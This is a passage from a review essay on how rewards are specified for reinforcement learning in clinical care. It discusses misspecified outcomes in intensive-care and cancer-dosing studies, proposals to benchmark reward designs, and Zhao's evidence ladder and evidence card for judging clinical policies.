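Separating the outcomes doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones. In their detailed 2021 survey of selected studies, Riachi and colleagues find an unsuitable outcome in the program that ordered blood tests in intensive care. One of its four outcomes was worsening organ failure, which a blood test can't directly change. Clinicians may test the sickest patients most often, and those patients may stay sick, so the records make frequent testing look harmful. Trading off the four outcomes differently wouldn't correct this unless the organ-failure score were ignored.

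Riachi and colleagues are also cautious about inferring rewards from records. This approach treats past care as optimal, which works against the aim of improving on it. Researchers could keep only the patients who did well, but these may be mostly the milder cases, and the program would then learn little about severe disease. The program also has to learn the best policy for each candidate reward in order to test it, and any error in the policy carries over into the reward. Riachi and colleagues suggest rejecting a candidate if its policy picks treatments that clinicians rarely or never gave.

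They still see an inferred reward as a useful starting point. They argue that a new policy shouldn't stray far from what clinicians do, so its reward should be close to the clinicians' own. Their example of ventilation and sedation counts against this, because very different reward weights led to similar policies there, which makes similar policies weak evidence of similar values. They suspect that the outcomes overlapped. A failed attempt to take a patient off the ventilator upsets vital signs and may also add hours on the machine, so penalising the failed attempt, the upset vital signs or the extra hours discourages the same mistake.

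The surveys differ on whether a plain survival reward is safer. Riachi and colleagues describe it as simpler and less prone to misspecification than a reward based on organ-failure scores, though harder to learn from. Yu and colleagues also find it more reasonable to give the reward at the end, when the real outcome is known, but add that a program that ignores hourly measurements altogether may miss important effects of treatment.

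Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) are more critical of survival as a reward in *Beyond Prediction*. They point out that 90-day mortality depends partly on factors outside clinical care, such as a patient's social and economic circumstances, and doesn't measure comfort. They say many programs still use oversimplified rewards such as death in hospital, which leave out long-term function, cost and quality of life. Their position is the stronger one for cancer drugs, because much of the harm these drugs cause is not fatal.

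Perera and colleagues selected 246 of 350 articles from a search covering 2020 to 2025. They did not formally assess quality, because the field has no established reporting standards. They say "many" without giving a percentage.

### Twelve rewards for cancer drugs

Teplytska, Ernst and colleagues (2024) summarise the reward in each reinforcement learning study they include in *Machine Learning Methods for Precision Dosing in Anticancer Drug Therapy*, so the rewards used for cancer drugs can be roughly counted. They searched three medical databases in March 2023 for work published since 2016, and two reviewers screened the results independently. A less formal search in February 2024 added three papers. Of the 17 studies that qualified, 12 used reinforcement learning. Eleven of those used simulated patients, and one used the records of 40 people with colon cancer.

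Going by these summaries, the 12 rewards divide as follows:

| What the reward covers | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| The tumour alone, or the tumour and death | 3 |
| The tumour together with drug dose, healthy cells or side effects | 7 |
| One blood measure, kept within a target range | 2 |

The middle row includes Yauney and Shah's program, although only some of its experiments penalised the dose. Most of the rewards take some account of harm, but several use a substitute for it, such as the amount of drug in the blood.

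Three of the studies set different aims or limits for different types of patient. One program treats the tumour aggressively in an ordinary adult, keeps the drug concentration low in a pregnant woman until she gives birth, and protects normal cells in an elderly person with several illnesses. Another aims to eradicate the tumour in young patients but balances tumour cells against normal cells in elderly ones. The third uses an immune-cell threshold of 50% of the starting level for patients in good health and 70% for those in poor health.

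These rewards are patient-specific in a limited sense, because the researchers decided what an elderly patient should want. Two 80-year-olds with opposite priorities would get the same reward if they were physically alike. None of the 12 summaries mentions asking patients what they want.

Teplytska and colleagues conclude that algorithms did especially well when the reward covered both efficacy and toxicity, and they recommend combining the two with measures that matter to patients. This is sensible, but the studies they reviewed can't really show that such rewards work better. The reviewers say they mostly couldn't compare the studies directly, because the studies used different methods for different treatments. They also didn't assess the quality of the evidence, because theirs was a scoping review.

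One of the included studies shows how rewards can make algorithms hard to compare. It adjusted doses of the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel to keep neutropenia (a shortage of one type of white blood cell) between grades 1 and 3, because grade 0 suggested that the dose was too weak and grade 4 was dangerous. Versions of the algorithm with and without reinforcement learning gave slightly different results. The researchers thought this might be because the two versions weighted grades 0 and 4 differently.

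Teplytska and colleagues also want patients to report side effects themselves, using the patient version of the standard adverse-event scale. Clinicians' reports may miss some of what patients feel, so this could improve the toxicity term. But it wouldn't measure how much toxicity a patient would accept for a given benefit.

### Two views of the bottleneck

*Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, 2025) argues that reward engineering is the bottleneck for using reinforcement learning on clinical records collected over time. Healthcare has no built-in score as games do, so someone has to construct, validate and interpret the reward. The position paper draws practical guidelines from case studies and calls for a change of culture, in which researchers benchmark and publish reward designs and get credit for them as research.

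In *medR*, Xu and colleagues cite this paper and agree that researchers have studied and benchmarked clinical rewards too little. They respond with the method described earlier, in which a language model helps to write the reward.

Benchmarks would help to find technical faults in rewards. The early-warning reward can score a death above a survival, which nobody would defend, and a standard set of test cases could expose this fault before anyone trained a program on the reward. But a benchmark needs an agreed right answer, and there is none for how much response should offset an episode of severe toxicity. Patients with w = 0.3 and w = 0.8 would grade the same reward differently.

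Yunfan Zhao (not the Yufan Zhao of the 2009 cancer paper) also uses the word "bottleneck" in a September 2026 review, but calls the bottleneck both empirical and normative. Better data can answer the empirical question of whether shorter stays lead to more readmissions, but how many days at home are worth one readmission is a normative question. Zhao accepts that learning rewards from preferences or ordinary language may make them easier to specify, but not that it removes the normative choice. A team that uses these methods should be able to trace each term in the reward to what a particular person or group asked for.

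Perera and colleagues fall between the two positions. They say that deciding what to optimise is often harder than optimising it, and they want clinical experts to help design rewards from the start. They also note that a technically optimal policy may be unacceptable to the people it affects, and they ask for multiple objectives and "robust preference elicitation", meaning dependable ways of finding out how people weigh outcomes against each other. Such a design would need preferences from patients as well as medical knowledge from clinicians.

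### The evidence ladder

Zhao organises the field by how far a policy has come towards use in care. The *evidence ladder* has six rungs:

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match the clinical decision? | Reasons for the choice of states, actions and reward, reviewed by the people concerned |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for rare treatments, missing data and unrecorded reasons for treatment |
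| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several methods of off-policy evaluation, with uncertainty and simple baselines |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Results for subgroups, other assumptions and worst cases |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real care? | Silent trials, randomised studies, controlled introduction |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, repeated checks and clear responsibility |

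Evidence on a higher rung depends on evidence on the lower ones. Even a prospective study, such as the small insulin trial, can't make up for a poor reward. If the reward leaves out something important to patients, a trial that measures only the rewarded outcome won't reveal the omission.

The reward matters especially on two rungs, formulation and stress testing. In formulation, a team should record who chose the objective and whose outcomes count. In stress testing, the team should vary the outcome definitions and the weights, then state the range over which the policy remains acceptable. Zhao wants researchers to treat this sensitivity analysis as a primary analysis.

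This is a good rule for a reward that applies to everyone, because one uncertain number determines the treatment of many people. It needs some care when weights are personal. In the three-dose example, patients with w = 0.42 and w = 0.44 should get different doses, and nothing is wrong with the reward. Zhao allows for something like this by recommending a Pareto front rather than a single weighted score when the trade-off is contested.

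To make studies comparable, Zhao proposes an *evidence card*, a structured record for each study. It would list every component of the reward with its scale and timing, all the limits, and the people who helped choose them. It would include at least one analysis with different weights or time horizons. If the reward uses a substitute such as a blood test, the card would include the evidence that the substitute is linked to patient benefit. It would also record the highest rung the study had reached. A card for the givinostat study would have to list the weights of 10, 7 and 5 and the people who picked them.

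The ladder comes from a targeted narrative review. Zhao started from earlier surveys and guidelines and followed their references through 2025, without aiming for a complete catalogue. Zhao also proposes the card but doesn't test whether it improves research. The review suggests what future reviews should record about each study, including its data source, evaluation methods and governance. The list omits how the researchers chose the reward, so future reviewers who follow it still couldn't say how often patients had any part in the choice.

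### The 2019 requests today

Later researchers have taken up each of the points that Yu and colleagues raised, though often in single studies:

| Request | Later work | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from preferences | Hüyük and colleagues compare treatment courses; Tan and colleagues use discharge summaries | The judgements come from simulated experts, an official allocation rule or a language model, not from patients |
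| Keep several objectives | Boominathan and colleagues for antibiotics; Bansal and Sharma for intensive care | Neither includes the toxicity of treatment |
| Infer the reward from behaviour | Bica and colleagues recover a simulated doctor's weights | Real records mix patients' values with clinicians' habits |
| Let preferences change | Zhong and Wang give each stage of treatment its own weight | A changed answer may also be a measurement error |
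| Find out what changing the numbers does | Lu and colleagues and Luo compare rewards on sepsis records | Each result covers one disease |

Researchers have made the clearest progress in accounting for preferences that change, which none of the seven early studies did. They have made the least progress in inferring preferences from behaviour, because better algorithms can't recover preferences that the records don't contain.

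Common practice has changed less than the methods. In April 2026, Tan and colleagues chose three commonly used rewards for comparison, and all three had hand-set formulas. *medDreamer*, by Xu and colleagues, uses a step reward for sepsis that has the same three terms as a 2017 reward described by Riachi and colleagues, and it applies one set of constants to all patients. Xu and Perera, who both worked on *medDreamer*, also co-wrote *Beyond Prediction*, the survey that asks for preference elicitation.
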